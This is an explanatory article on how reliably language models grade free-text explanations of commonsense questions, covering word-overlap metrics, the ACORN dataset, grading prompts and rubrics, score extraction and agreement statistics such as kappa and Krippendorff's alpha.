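# The reliability of language models as graders of free-text explanations and commonsense reasoning

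## What does it mean to grade an explanation, and why use a language model?

Language models often answer a question and then add a few sentences of justification. Grading such an explanation means giving it a score or label for quality. Since 2023, researchers have often used a second language model to do this, prompting it with the question, the explanation and grading instructions. A model in this role is a *grader*, though much of the literature uses the term "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for "large language model"). The text it grades is the *candidate explanation*.

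Commonsense questions suit the study of grading because almost any adult can answer them, and the hard part is putting the reason into words. In BCOPA, a test of such questions, each item describes a situation and offers two possible causes or effects. One item gives the situation "The man was bitten by mosquitoes" and asks for the cause: (a) "He fell asleep on his couch" or (b) "He went camping in the woods". The answer is (b). Brassard's doctoral thesis, *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs’ Commonsense Reasoning Abilities* (2025), reprints a paid online worker's explanation that a man asleep on his couch is indoors, where mosquitoes are rare, whereas they are "prevalent in wooded areas", so the camping trip is the more likely cause. Five people rated this explanation, and the rating that most of them chose, the *majority label*, was five stars out of five.

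A program can check the answer in one step, since the letter either is b or is not. The explanation has no such key.

### Why comparing words does not work

The crudest automatic check is exact matching against a *reference answer*, a known good answer or explanation. It would reject nearly every good explanation, because two people seldom write the same sentence. Word-overlap metrics are more forgiving. The two commonest are BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which comes from summarisation. BLEU measures how much of the candidate's wording also occurs in the reference, and ROUGE mainly how much of the reference's wording turns up in the candidate. For one candidate and one reference,

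BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-word sequences that the reference also contains, and BP is a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference. Users often multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference for the mosquito item is "Mosquitoes are common in the woods and rare indoors." Swapping "common" and "rare" gives "Mosquitoes are rare in the woods and common indoors," which is false and supports the couch as the answer. It still gets a BLEU score of about 39 out of 100, because it matches the reference on all nine words, four of eight word pairs, two of seven triples and one of six four-word sequences. "Forests swarm with biting insects, while living rooms have few" is a good explanation, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

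Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, make the same general point that two explanations can both be correct while their BLEU or ROUGE similarity is low. In the largest direct test cited here, *e-ViL*, Kayser and colleagues (2021) collected human ratings of 3,566 machine-written explanations of answers about images and compared them with ten automatic metrics. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The best metric, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of meaning instead of the words themselves, and its correlation was only 0.293. On the items about visual commonsense, the correlations for BLEU and ROUGE were 0.03 to 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kayser and colleagues suggest that these explanations are more speculative,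 so there are more ways to explain the same thing. The mosquito item has no picture, but it can also be explained in many ways.

A second problem is that the reference explanations can be poor. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) carefully wrote their own explanations for questions in CoS-E, an early collection of commonsense explanations, and scored them against the dataset's references. Their explanations got a BLEU score of 0.51 out of 100, while the model they had trained on the dataset got 5.17. This was largely because the references were bad. For a question whose answer is "cooties", the reference reads "american horror comedy film directed". Human raters who were shown 100 examples accepted 16% of the dataset's own explanations and 30% of the model's. A high overlap score on such data partly reflects imitation of the dataset's faults.

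Researchers still use these metrics despite their problems. *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations* (2022) calls BLEU, the task's official metric, "too harsh" for explanations and adds other metrics and human judges. A survey, *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), asks every study of written explanations to include at least some human evaluation. Yet *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) counted 634 uses of automatic metrics in conference papers and found that BLEU and ROUGE were still the most common.

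### What human raters look for

The mosquito explanation comes from *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024), a dataset built to test whether language models can rate explanations. It holds 3,500 explanations, half for BCOPA and half for CommonsenseQA, a test with five answer options per question. Five people rated each explanation on eight criteria, for a total of 140,000 ratings. A *criterion* is one aspect of quality that gets its own score, and the *rubric* is the written set of criteria and score descriptions that a rater applies.

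The explanations range from nonsense to careful argument. For CommonsenseQA the team took 500 from CoS-E and 500 from ECQA, its more thorough successor, and had the language model GPT-3.5 write 500 more. For BCOPA it took the best- and worst-rated explanations for 250 questions from its own earlier collection, COPA-SSE. It then added 500 new ones from hand-picked workers and 500 from GPT-3.5. The remaining 500 are polished copies of CoS-E and COPA-SSE explanations, which GPT-3.5 rewrote for fluency only. They are there because good writing usually accompanies every other virtue, and a grader could look competent by rewarding fluency alone. Polishing did little for the stars. Raters found 34% of the original CoS-E explanations well written and 72% of the polished ones, but the mean overall rating went only from 1.89 to 2.06. (The team polished only some of the originals, so the comparison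 is rough.)

The table gives the majority labels on the eight criteria for the mosquito explanation and for GPT-3.5's answer to a second item. In that item, a woman woke up either because she took sleeping pills (a) or because her husband was snoring (b). GPT-3.5 chose the pills and called them "a direct cause of awakening".

| Criterion | What the rater judges | Labels | Mosquitoes | Sleeping pills |
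|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Which answer the explanation argues for | a, b, …, none | b | a |
| Overall | General quality | 1 to 5 stars | 5 | 1 |
| Well-written | Grammar, fluency, coherence | yes, no | yes | yes |
| Related | Relevance to question and answer | yes, no | yes | yes |
| Factual | Truth of any general facts in it | yes, no, not applicable | yes | no |
| New information | How much it adds to the question and answer | none, some, sufficient, ample | ample | some |
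| Unnecessary information | Presence of statements that do not belong | yes, no | no | no |
| Contrastive | Whether it also deals with the other answer | yes, no | yes | yes |

The two explanations have the same labels on four of the eight criteria, but their ratings differ by four stars. Under the rubric, raters were supposed to consider each criterion separately, and here they did. Raters sometimes let a general impression, or their judgment of one criterion, affect their other scores, which is known as *halo*. Here, it would have shown up as a "no" for the sleeping-pill writer's grammar, which was sound.

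Brassard and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the overall star rating from the other seven labels. Its mean squared error was 0.37, so a typical error was about 0.6 of a star. New information accounted for 58% of the feature importance (each label's share of the total contribution to the predictions), factual correctness for 20%, unnecessary information for 9%, good writing for 7%, contrast for 4%, support for the right answer for 2% and relatedness for 0%. About 93% of the explanations were related to their question, so relatedness varied too little to help much in predicting the rating, and its score doesn't show that raters forgive irrelevance.

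It makes sense that new information should count for so much, since a restatement can be fluent and true but useless. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths*. Asked to explain why "The school was open for summer" goes against common sense, a model produced "The school wasn't open for summer". It left out the idea that summer is vacation time.

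*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, found almost no correlation between new information and acceptability. Raters judged whether each explanation was acceptable, yes or no, and also rated its separate qualities. New information had the weakest correlation with acceptability, at 0.05, and grammar the strongest, at 0.31. These figures are not directly comparable with ACORN's 58%, because a correlation is a different quantity from a feature importance and the raters answered different questions. A bare but correct sentence may well pass as acceptable and still be far from five stars. The 58% is best read as describing ACORN's explanations and star scale, and the same weights may not hold for a grader built for another purpose.

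### What human rating costs

Brassard and colleagues paid $0.25 per completed form, which they put at roughly $20 an hour. At that rate, a rater spends 45 seconds on an explanation and its eight labels. Five forms for each of 3,500 explanations come to about $4,400 and 220 hours of work, excluding platform fees and recruitment. Some 700 people took a qualification test on six explanations, 201 went on to trial rounds, and the team picked 28 of them by hand. The cost is modest for one dataset, but a developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a model has to pay for ratings of twenty new sets of explanations.

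Human evaluations are also difficult to repeat. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, point out that the same raters are hard to recruit twice, and that those who do return will probably rate differently because they have already seen the task.

Human raters often disagree. ACORN's 28 raters had passed a strict selection and worked from the same rubric, yet Brassard reports that their average overall ratings ran from 2.66 to 3.72 stars. A rater's tendency to score lower or higher than others is called *severity*. Raters also differ over which explanations are good. Researchers usually measure this as *chance-corrected agreement*, because raw agreement includes matches that would happen by chance. If two people each ticked "related" at random 93% of the time, they would agree on about 87% of the items. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for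 this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance. ACORN's raters reached 0.87 on which answer an explanation supports, 0.61 on the overall stars and only 0.37 on whether it is well written. Wiegreffe and colleagues got 0.48 for their ratings of CommonsenseQA explanations. Expertise does not remove the disagreement, at least for fiction. Three certified English teachers whom Chiang and Lee hired to rate short stories had alphas between −0.21 and 0.33.

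### From crowdworkers to language models

The first datasets of commonsense explanations were made to train models, with less thought given to grading. CoS-E appeared in 2019 with one crowdworker's explanation per question. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) sorted 1,221 of these by hand and found that 88% added no background knowledge. ECQA followed in 2021 with explanations that also address the wrong options. Yao and colleagues counted an average of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) per ECQA explanation, against 9 in the same version of CoS-E. Late in 2021 Wiegreffe and colleagues had crowdworkers judge explanations instead of writing them. GPT-3 wrote several candidates per question, the crowdworkers marked each as acceptable or not, and a small model was trained on those marks to filter new ones. In May 2023 Chiang and Lee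 skipped the training and gave language models the same instructions and questions that human raters get. A month later *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In 2024 ACORN applied the method to commonsense explanations and found that agreement with human ratings varied by criterion.

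A language model needs no recruitment, can grade thousands of explanations in the time a person needs for a few dozen, and can give a written reason for each score. It can also be given the human rubric word for word, in what is called a *verbatim prompt*. But early evidence showed that a model can distinguish between two groups of texts and still be a poor guide to the quality of a single text. Chiang and Lee had models and teachers rate 200 human stories and 200 by the weak model GPT-2. The two strongest models preferred the human stories, as the teachers did, but agreed with the teachers much less closely on individual stories. For one of those two models, the rank correlation with the teachers (Kendall's tau, which has the same end points as Spearman's) lay between 0.12 and 0.43, depending on the criterion.

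In *pointwise grading*, the grader scores one explanation on its own, such as by giving the mosquito explanation five stars. In *pairwise grading*, it sees two explanations for the same item, such as the mosquito explanation and the bare remark that mosquitoes bite campers, and picks the better one. Either kind can include a reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) treats tests of both kinds as the traditional baselines for evaluating graders. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs to grade rises quickly as explanations are added. Ten explanations make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. They also note that pointwise grading may miss small differences, and that its scores are likely to shift more when the grading model changes.

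### A steady grade and a correct one

*Reliability* is how consistent a score is when the grading is repeated or an irrelevant detail changes. *Validity* is how well the score measures the intended quality. A grader that gives the mosquito explanation two stars on all ten runs is perfectly reliable across those runs, but its score is not valid if the explanation deserves five stars. Zheng and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt made GPT-4's verdicts more consistent, but warned that high consistency may not imply high accuracy.

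The two faults need different fixes. If a scale's readings vary between 68 and 72 kg, the average of many readings will be close to the true weight. Averaging doesn't help with the scale that always reads 3 kg too high, so its owner has to test it with a known weight. For a grader, the equivalent of the known weight is an *anchor set*, a fixed set of human-scored items used to calibrate the grader or detect when it has changed.

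An invalid measure can also look good at first. A grader that only counted words would be perfectly consistent, and it would rank ECQA's explanations above CoS-E's, as ACORN's raters did (3.05 stars against 1.89). But that agreement would be luck, and the grader would also give long-winded nonsense a high score.

An explanation can be graded for *plausibility* or *faithfulness*. Plausibility is how likely or convincing the explanation seems to a reader, and faithfulness is whether it reflects how the system reached its answer. Suppose a model always picks the second option, answers (b) to the mosquito item, and then writes the passage about wooded areas. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. "I chose the second option because I always do" would be faithful, but no rater would give it five stars. Narang and colleagues conceded that their own system could "just make up a reasonable-sounding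 explanation".

Under ACORN's rubric, raters imagine that an AI system offers them the explanation and judge whether it convinces them. This measures plausibility. Only the "supports" criterion bears on faithfulness, and it can show that an explanation is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. If a model answers (b) while its explanation supports the couch, the explanation cannot be a true account of the choice. If both point to (b), the explanation passes the check. Brassard calls this check necessary but not sufficient, since the model that always picks the second option passes it too.

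## How is the grading prompt built?

A grading prompt replaces the instructions and training a human rater would get. It usually contains a task instruction, the criteria with their permitted labels, the *structured context* (labelled material such as the question and the answer options), the explanation to be graded and a required output format. Some prompts also include graded examples or a reference answer.

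The prompt below is for the mosquito item. It follows the order of Brassard's default prompt, but has simpler wording, an added line on the output format and a shortened explanation.

```
Rate the explanation below on eight criteria.
1. Which answer does it argue for? (a, b, none)
2. How good is it as a whole? (1, 2, 3, 4, 5)
3. Is the writing clear and correct? (no, yes)
4. Does it relate to the question and the answers? (no, yes)
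5. Are its facts true? (N/A, no, yes)
6. How much new information does it add? (none, some, sufficient, ample)
7. Does it include anything unnecessary? (no, yes)
8. Does it also deal with the other answer? (no, yes)
Reply with eight numbered lines and one label per line.
```

QUESTION: The man was bitten by mosquitoes. What was the cause?
Option a: He fell asleep on his couch.
Option b: He went camping in the woods.

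EXPLANATION: Mosquitoes are rare indoors, where the couch is, and
common in the woods, so he probably got the bites while camping.
```

A grader that matched the majority labels for the full explanation would return this:

```
1. b
2. 5
3. yes
4. yes
5. yes
6. ample
7. no
8. yes
```

(The shortened version might earn only "sufficient" on line 6.)

### What each part does

The task instruction can be a single sentence, as it is here. A longer one can also specify a point of view for the grader, such as that of the AI user in ACORN's guidelines. The short prompt specifies none, so a grader could just as well mark the text as a teacher or copy-editor would.

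The structured context separates the question from the text under review. The default prompt doesn't mark (b) as the correct answer, so the grader has to work that out. This is easy for the question about mosquito bites, but on a harder question the grader may make the same mistake as the writer, which is the main reason to add a reference answer. The order of the parts also matters. Putting the instructions after the explanation changed more labels than any other rewording Brassard tried on GPT-3.5.

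Each criterion has a fixed list of labels. "N/A" is for explanations that state no general facts, such as "The darkness is filled with snowflakes", an example from ACORN's guidelines. "Yes" is the bad label on criterion 7, unlike on the other yes/no criteria.

The short prompt's one-line criteria don't settle, for example, whether the false claim in the sleeping-pill explanation counts as new information under criterion 6. According to the FAQ in the guidelines, raters should ignore truth when they judge new information and record the error under factual correctness. ACORN's raters labelled the sleeping-pill explanation this way. The guidelines also describe each star rating and explain what counts as unnecessary, such as mentioning a mouse's four legs when explaining why it ate some cheese.

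Graded examples show the labels in use. ACORN's guidelines include three, with overall ratings of one, four and five stars. None is labeled "no" for relatedness or factual correctness, "some" for new information or "yes" for contrast, and none is rated two or three stars, although 41% of ACORN's explanations are. A grader has to infer how to use these labels from their definitions. That may be enough when the definition is clear, since graders matched human raters very closely on contrast even though the examples show only one of its two labels.

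### Which design works best?

For ACORN, Brassard and colleagues varied three features of the prompt. They asked the model to grade one criterion per call or all eight at once. They used a short default prompt, a vote over several versions of it, or a verbatim copy of the human guidelines. They gave the short prompts either no examples or the three from the guidelines, which the verbatim prompt already contained. They ranked the resulting designs, up to ten in all, by correlation with the majority labels.

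The verbatim prompt with all eight criteria in one call performed best. This was true for every model according to the paper's appendix, but for "most models" according to the main text and Brassard's thesis. Neither work gives scores for the other designs, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may depend less on detailed instructions.

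A single call did best, which is a little surprising. Each token a language model writes depends on all the text before it, so when a grader labels eight criteria in a row, the third label can depend on the first two, which can cause a halo effect. Separate calls keep earlier labels from affecting later ones, but they raise the number of calls for ACORN from 3,500 to 28,000. A single call may have done better because the criteria help to define each other. With both "factual" and "new information" in its prompt, a grader may be less likely to mark down false information twice.

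Voting over several versions of the short prompt did not help. Voting cancels errors that differ between versions, but every version leaves out the same definitions, so they probably lead to many of the same errors, which voting cannot correct.

A verbatim prompt also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the model and the human raters get the same instructions. If the model worked from a summary of the rubric, its disagreements with the raters could come from the summary rather than from the model's judgment.

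Brassard and colleagues chose the winning design by its correlation with human majority labels, then used the same measure to report how good the graders were. Choosing the best of ten designs this way slightly inflates the winner's score. The effect is probably small with 3,500 explanations, but a team with only 50 human-rated items could easily pick a prompt that scored well by chance. That team would do better to choose the prompt on one half of the items and test it on the other.

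### Prompts for stories and unlikely outcomes

A BCOPA item takes up three lines. Stories need more care because their parts can support different interpretations. In SemEval-2026 Task 5, a research competition on a shared dataset, systems rate from 1 to 5 how plausible a given meaning of an ambiguous word is in a short story. They rate a word meaning rather than an explanation, but the judgment relies on the same kind of everyday knowledge. In one story, John has been saving for an anniversary. He tells his girlfriend he will give her a ring and looks forward to buying the jewellery. The proposed meaning of "ring" is "a characteristic sound", which received an average human rating of 1.

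Wu, Markchom and Liang (2026), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, wrote two prompts for this task. The first describes the five ratings, notes that the ending matters most and gives five graded examples, one for each rating. They used only examples on which all human raters had agreed. The second prompt has no examples. It casts the model as an impartial evaluator and breaks the judgment into three questions: whether the setup makes the meaning likely, whether the sentence with the word supports it, and whether the ending confirms it. Three decision rules then limit the rating:

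- A meaning that the ending clearly contradicts gets a 1 or a 2.
- Where the evidence is mixed or unclear, the grader takes the lower of the ratings that seem plausible.
- A 5 needs explicit confirmation in the ending, and nothing elsewhere may contradict it.

The first rule settles John's story, since the ending is about jewellery.

Switching from the first prompt to the second raised GPT-5.2's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.635 to 0.717. Wu and colleagues credit the decision rules. They may be right, but the second prompt also dropped the examples and added the three questions and the impartial role, so the comparison can't show which change helped. They also conclude that the prompt matters more than model size. This holds at most among the GPT models they tested, since the small model Llama-3.2-3B reached a correlation of only 0.134 with the second prompt.

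Another weakness of the three questions is that the prompt allows only a single integer as output, so nobody can check whether the model judged the three parts separately. In one failed case, set in a library, a grader gave the meaning "hold back to a later time" for the word "shelved" a 5, while the human average was 1.4. According to Wu and colleagues, both the setup and the ending supported only the meaning "place on a shelf", so a grader that followed the ending would have given a low rating. They see a conflict between the priority of the ending and human judgment, but the grader seems more likely to have failed to weigh the ending at all. Written answers to the three questions would have shown where the judgment went wrong.

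Decision rules also affect how strictly the model grades. The second rule lowers the score in every doubtful case, which improves agreement with the human raters if they were strict about such cases but reduces it if they tended to settle on a 3. A rule that improves agreement on one dataset should therefore be retested on the next.

Pairwise grading needs a different prompt. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models find explanations for observations. One of its datasets, UNcommonsense, pairs everyday situations with unlikely outcomes. For example, Cameron invites her friends to a barbecue and they end up bored. One explanation could be that she had planned nothing besides the food. A model writes an explanation for the outcome, and the grader compares it with one written by a crowdworker.

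The grader has to choose the explanation that makes the outcome less surprising. The prompt tells it to favour explanations that fit the context and supply the missing link, and to penalise contradiction, irrelevance, implausibility and vagueness. It also includes the instruction "Do not prefer length, detail, fluency, polish, or AI-like style", because a model's text is often longer and smoother than a crowdworker's, and a grader that preferred such writing would choose the model's explanations for their style.

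The instruction can conflict with the rest of the prompt, which also favours explanations that are specific to the context and leave little information missing. Suppose one explanation of the barbecue is "There was nothing to do but eat", and the other adds that the guests were strangers to each other and that it rained. The second is more specific and leaves less unexplained, but it is also longer and more detailed, so two careful graders could read the same prompt and pick different winners.

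The prompt allows two kinds of tie, one for two good explanations and one for two bad ones. A single label for ties would hide whether the explanations were good or bad. For example, if a model wins 90 of 200 comparisons, loses 50 and ties 60, the model and the crowdworker may each have written 60 good explanations in the tied comparisons, or 60 bad ones. Salimi and colleagues count ties separately from wins.

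Their other prompts use reference answers in different ways. On UNcommonsense, the grader compares the model's answer with a reference that isn't labeled as one, and it can reject the reference. On e-CARE, the model has to state the general principle that links a cause to its effect, and the grader marks the answer valid or invalid without a reference. The grader must judge whether the principle explains the link, and reject any answer that only restates the cause and effect. For medical diagnoses, the grader matches the model's answers against a reference list, accepting synonyms and abbreviations but no broader or narrower disease. This strictness suits diagnoses because they have standard names. On the mosquito item, a grader this strict would reject good explanations for their wording, as BLEU does.

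### Writing the rubric

A rubric has to turn "a good explanation" into questions that different raters will answer the same way. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) designed one in *Rubrik's Cube* for explanations of multiple-choice answers, drawing on how teachers mark written work. They tried it on commonsense questions, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay scoring. The rubric sorts explanations into three types, each including the requirements of the one before.

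| Type | What it must contain | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | The choice and a reason for it | Grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
| Justification | Also evidence for the reason | Also plausible evidence |
| Argument | Also emotional appeals or qualifiers, such as "undeniably" | Also a clear stance |

The rater starts at the top of the table and answers yes or no at each step. An explanation that lacks a choice or a reason has no type, and the rating ends. If it has both, the rater checks the six qualities of a commentary. If any answer is "no", the explanation is a bad commentary and the rating ends. If all six are "yes", the rater looks for evidence next and continues down the table.

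If the mosquito and sleeping-pill explanations both pass the six checks, the mosquito explanation would be a good justification because it contains a choice (the camping trip), a reason, and general knowledge about mosquitoes that supports the reason. The sleeping-pill explanation has the same structure, but its evidence is implausible, so it would be a bad justification.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues took care to keep the qualities distinct. They collected about two dozen terms from earlier research, kept seven and coined an eighth. They dropped "clarity" because the definitions they found were too vague, and "fluency" because it overlapped with grammar and conciseness. When qualities overlap, a single flaw can lower two scores, which looks like a halo effect even if the rater has made no mistake. ACORN's rubric instead combines grammar, fluency and coherence under "well-written". Its raters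 agreed least on that criterion, possibly in part because it combines several qualities.

The prompt gives an acceptable and an unacceptable example for each quality. The pair for conciseness is clear. It concerns an option that describes a woman who explains how to use a lawnmower and then cuts the grass. The unacceptable explanation repeats this description, while the acceptable one notes that the option fits the sequence of events. In the pair for appropriateness, both examples praise an essay's tenses and story, and the unacceptable one differs mainly in an odd verb and a remark in brackets, so it's hard to see what general rule a person or a model should take from them.

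The stopping rule has a larger drawback. If an explanation has excellent evidence but one redundant sentence, the rater labels it a bad commentary without assessing the evidence. This matters in practice because lack of conciseness was by far the most common reason language models' explanations were rated bad. ACORN's approach, which labels every criterion regardless of the others, would be better for a user who wants to know whether the facts are right.

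Yes/no questions make it possible to grade an explanation without asking the grader for a final verdict. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues had GPT-4o answer only the questions about parts and qualities, not judge whether the explanation was good or bad overall. They did this to limit self-bias, a model's tendency to favour its own writing, since GPT-4o had written some of the explanations. The two human evaluators' agreement on the types was 0.86, on a measure that the team devised for this rubric. The score isn't comparable with ACORN's alphas, and a rater who often chooses "justification", the most common type, can inflate it.

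Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide a student's work. The best evidence on this comes from *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), in which GPT-4o and four instructors scored 20 handwritten answers to a three-part physics exam problem. Students had to calculate the flight time of a stone launched from a roof, its velocity on impact and whether it would land in a nearby pool.

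The first rubric gave one score from 0 to 3 for each of six skills across the whole solution. The second was a checklist with separate points for reasoning steps, intermediate results and final answers in each part. Suppose a student gets one sign wrong and has the stone start downwards. The flight time comes out as 2.0 seconds instead of 4.1, and the stone lands 35 metres away, short of the pool, instead of 70 metres away, in the pool. The impact velocity is still correct. A rater using the first rubric has to decide how much to lower the scores for one error that affects only some of the results. With the checklist, the student loses only the points for the steps and results that are wrong.

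Tang and colleagues report that the checklist gave more consistent scores than the holistic rubric. Including a worked example in the prompt mattered less, and the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, had little effect. Agreement between GPT-4o and the instructors was lowest on answers of middling quality, which involve most of the decisions about partial credit. But the evidence for the checklist is weak. Each rubric was used on a different set of ten answers, the checklist was always used second, and its six skills differed from those in the holistic rubric. Easier answers or more practised instructors could account for some of the improvement.

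A checklist for the mosquito item might give one point for the rarity of mosquitoes indoors, one for their number in the woods and one for linking these facts to the answer. It would be easy to apply, but someone would have to write one for every question, and it would give too few points to a sound explanation that uses different reasoning, such as one about spending hours outdoors after dusk. Commonsense questions have more acceptable explanations than physics problems do, so a checklist may help less in grading them.

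### Reading out the score

The grader replies in text, which a program has to turn into data. ACORN's graders returned a list of criteria and labels. Brassard and colleagues extracted the labels with fixed rules, passed the replies that the rules couldn't handle to a language model, and inspected the remaining failures by hand. Most of these were replies that broke the required format, such as "Somewhat" where the only options were yes and no. The final failure rate was under 0.2% for three of the four main graders and 2.7% for Gemma-2.

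The team left the failures out of the analysis. This hardly matters at a failure rate of 0.2%, but at 2.7% it could make a grader look slightly better than it is, because a grader is likely to write "Somewhat" about borderline cases, where it would most often disagree with people. A stricter output format reduces the problem. Salimi and colleagues asked for JSON, a standard data format with named fields, in several of their prompts, and they also enforced a fixed schema for the medical diagnoses.

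The next step is to convert the labels into numbers. In ACORN's averages, "yes" for factual correctness counts as 1, "no" as 0 and "N/A" as −1. An explanation that states no facts therefore ranks below one that states a falsehood. New information runs from 0 for "none" to 3 for "ample", so an explanation labelled "sufficient" gets 2 out of 3, or 67%. When Brassard used a grader on explanations by GPT-4, they averaged only 76% for new information, even though every one had been labelled "sufficient" or "ample".

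Some prompts also ask for a reason. The written reason can influence the grade only if it comes first, because each token depends only on the text before it. Salimi and colleagues put the label first and a one-sentence reason after it. That reason may help a person spot a bad grade, but it could also be a plausible story made up afterwards. The order matters less for models that reason at length before they begin their reply.

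A whole-number grade also loses detail. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's ratings clustered at whole numbers, as the prompt required, while the human averages fell anywhere between 1 and 5. Rounding the human averages would by itself produce an error of about a quarter of a point on average. GPT-5.2 with the first prompt was off by 0.79, so a finer scale would have removed at most a third of its error.

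There is a way to get finer scores without changing the scale. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each of the permitted grades. In *G-Eval* (2023), Liu and colleagues introduced a score that uses all of these probabilities instead of only the grade that the model prints:

score = Σ p(s) × s

Here s runs over the permitted grades, and p(s) is the probability the model assigns to grade s. If these probabilities don't add up to 1, dividing each by their sum corrects this.

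Suppose a grader gives the mosquito explanation a probability of 0.6 for five stars, 0.3 for four and 0.1 for three. Its weighted score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.5. For a second explanation, the probabilities are 0.5 for five stars, 0.2 for four, 0.1 for three and 0.2 for two, so its weighted score is 4.0. Five stars is the most likely grade for both, so the printed grades would be the same, but the weighted scores rank the mosquito explanation higher.

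The method needs access to the probabilities, which some providers don't give. Without them, one can run the same prompt many times with some randomness and average the grades, but this takes many times the compute. The method also works less well when the grader writes its reasons first, because the reasons often determine the grade and leave almost all the probability on one number. The average can also mislead. If a grader puts half its probability on one star and half on five, the weighted score is 3, a grade to which it gave no probability. The formula needs labels with a natural order, so it suits the stars and the four steps of new information, but not "N/A" or the choice between (a) and (b).

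## How are the grades checked against human ratings?

To check a grader, a team has people rate a sample of explanations, runs the grader on the same sample and compares the two sets of labels, one criterion at a time. The human label is usually decided by majority vote. Five raters can split two, two and one on a star rating, and in ACORN Brassard and colleagues broke such ties in favour of the better label. Several statistics can summarise the comparison, and a grader may do well on one but poorly on another.

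### Agreement beyond chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of explanations that the grader and people label the same way. Chance matches can inflate it greatly. About 93% of ACORN's explanations are related to their question, so a grader that always answered "yes" would agree with people about 93% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if the grader and the people assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually do. pₑ is calculated by multiplying the grader's frequency for each label by the people's frequency for it, then adding the products. For the grader that always answers "yes", pₑ is 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 0 = 0.93. This equals its raw agreement, so its kappa is 0.

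Another grader assesses the explanations. Out of 100 explanations, it correctly rejects four of the seven unrelated ones and wrongly rejects three of the 93 related ones.

| | Grader: related | Grader: unrelated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: related | 90 | 3 | 93 |
| People: unrelated | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The second grader's raw agreement is 94%. Chance agreement is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54. The two graders differ by one point in raw agreement, but only the second could help filter out irrelevant explanations.

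Kappa doesn't distinguish between missed failures and false alarms, although a developer may mind missed failures much more. It also depends on how common each label is. If only 1% of the explanations were unrelated and the second grader kept the same error rates, its raw agreement would rise to 96% but its kappa would fall to 0.23. Comparing kappas between criteria or datasets with different label frequencies is therefore risky.

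### Measures for star ratings

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, so giving four stars instead of five costs as much as giving one. Quadratic weighted kappa, a standard measure in essay scoring, makes larger disagreements count for more:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of explanations to which people give i stars and the grader gives j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and k is the number of labels. On a five-star scale, a one-star disagreement has a weight of 1/16 and a four-star disagreement a weight of 1.

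Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same explanation, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha can be computed for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. Disagreement can be all-or-nothing, as for "related", or can increase with the distance between two ratings, as for stars.

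Rank correlation measures only how closely the grader's ordering of the explanations matches the human ordering. *Mean absolute error* is the average size of the difference between the grader's rating and the human one. *Mean bias* is the average of the grader's rating minus the human rating, so a negative value means that the grader gives lower ratings than people do on average.

An invented example shows how these measures differ. People have rated 100 explanations, giving two, three, four and five stars to 25 each. Three graders then rate the same explanations. The harsh grader gives each one a star less than people did. The swapping grader swaps two stars with three, and four with five. The constant grader gives every explanation four stars.

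| Measure | Harsh | Swapping | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Kappa | −0.23 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 | undefined |
| Mean absolute error | 1 star | 1 star | 1 star |
| Mean bias | −1 star | 0 | +0.5 stars |

All three graders are off by one star on average, so they have the same mean absolute error. The constant grader has the highest raw agreement, even though it is the only useless one. The harsh grader never gives the right rating, but its rank correlation is perfect. Its ratings are good enough for ranking explanations, but a team that used them to keep everything with at least four stars would lose half of the explanations it should keep. Mean bias shows that the harsh grader rates too low, and adding one star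 to each of its ratings fixes this. The swapping grader has a mean bias of zero only because its errors cancel out.

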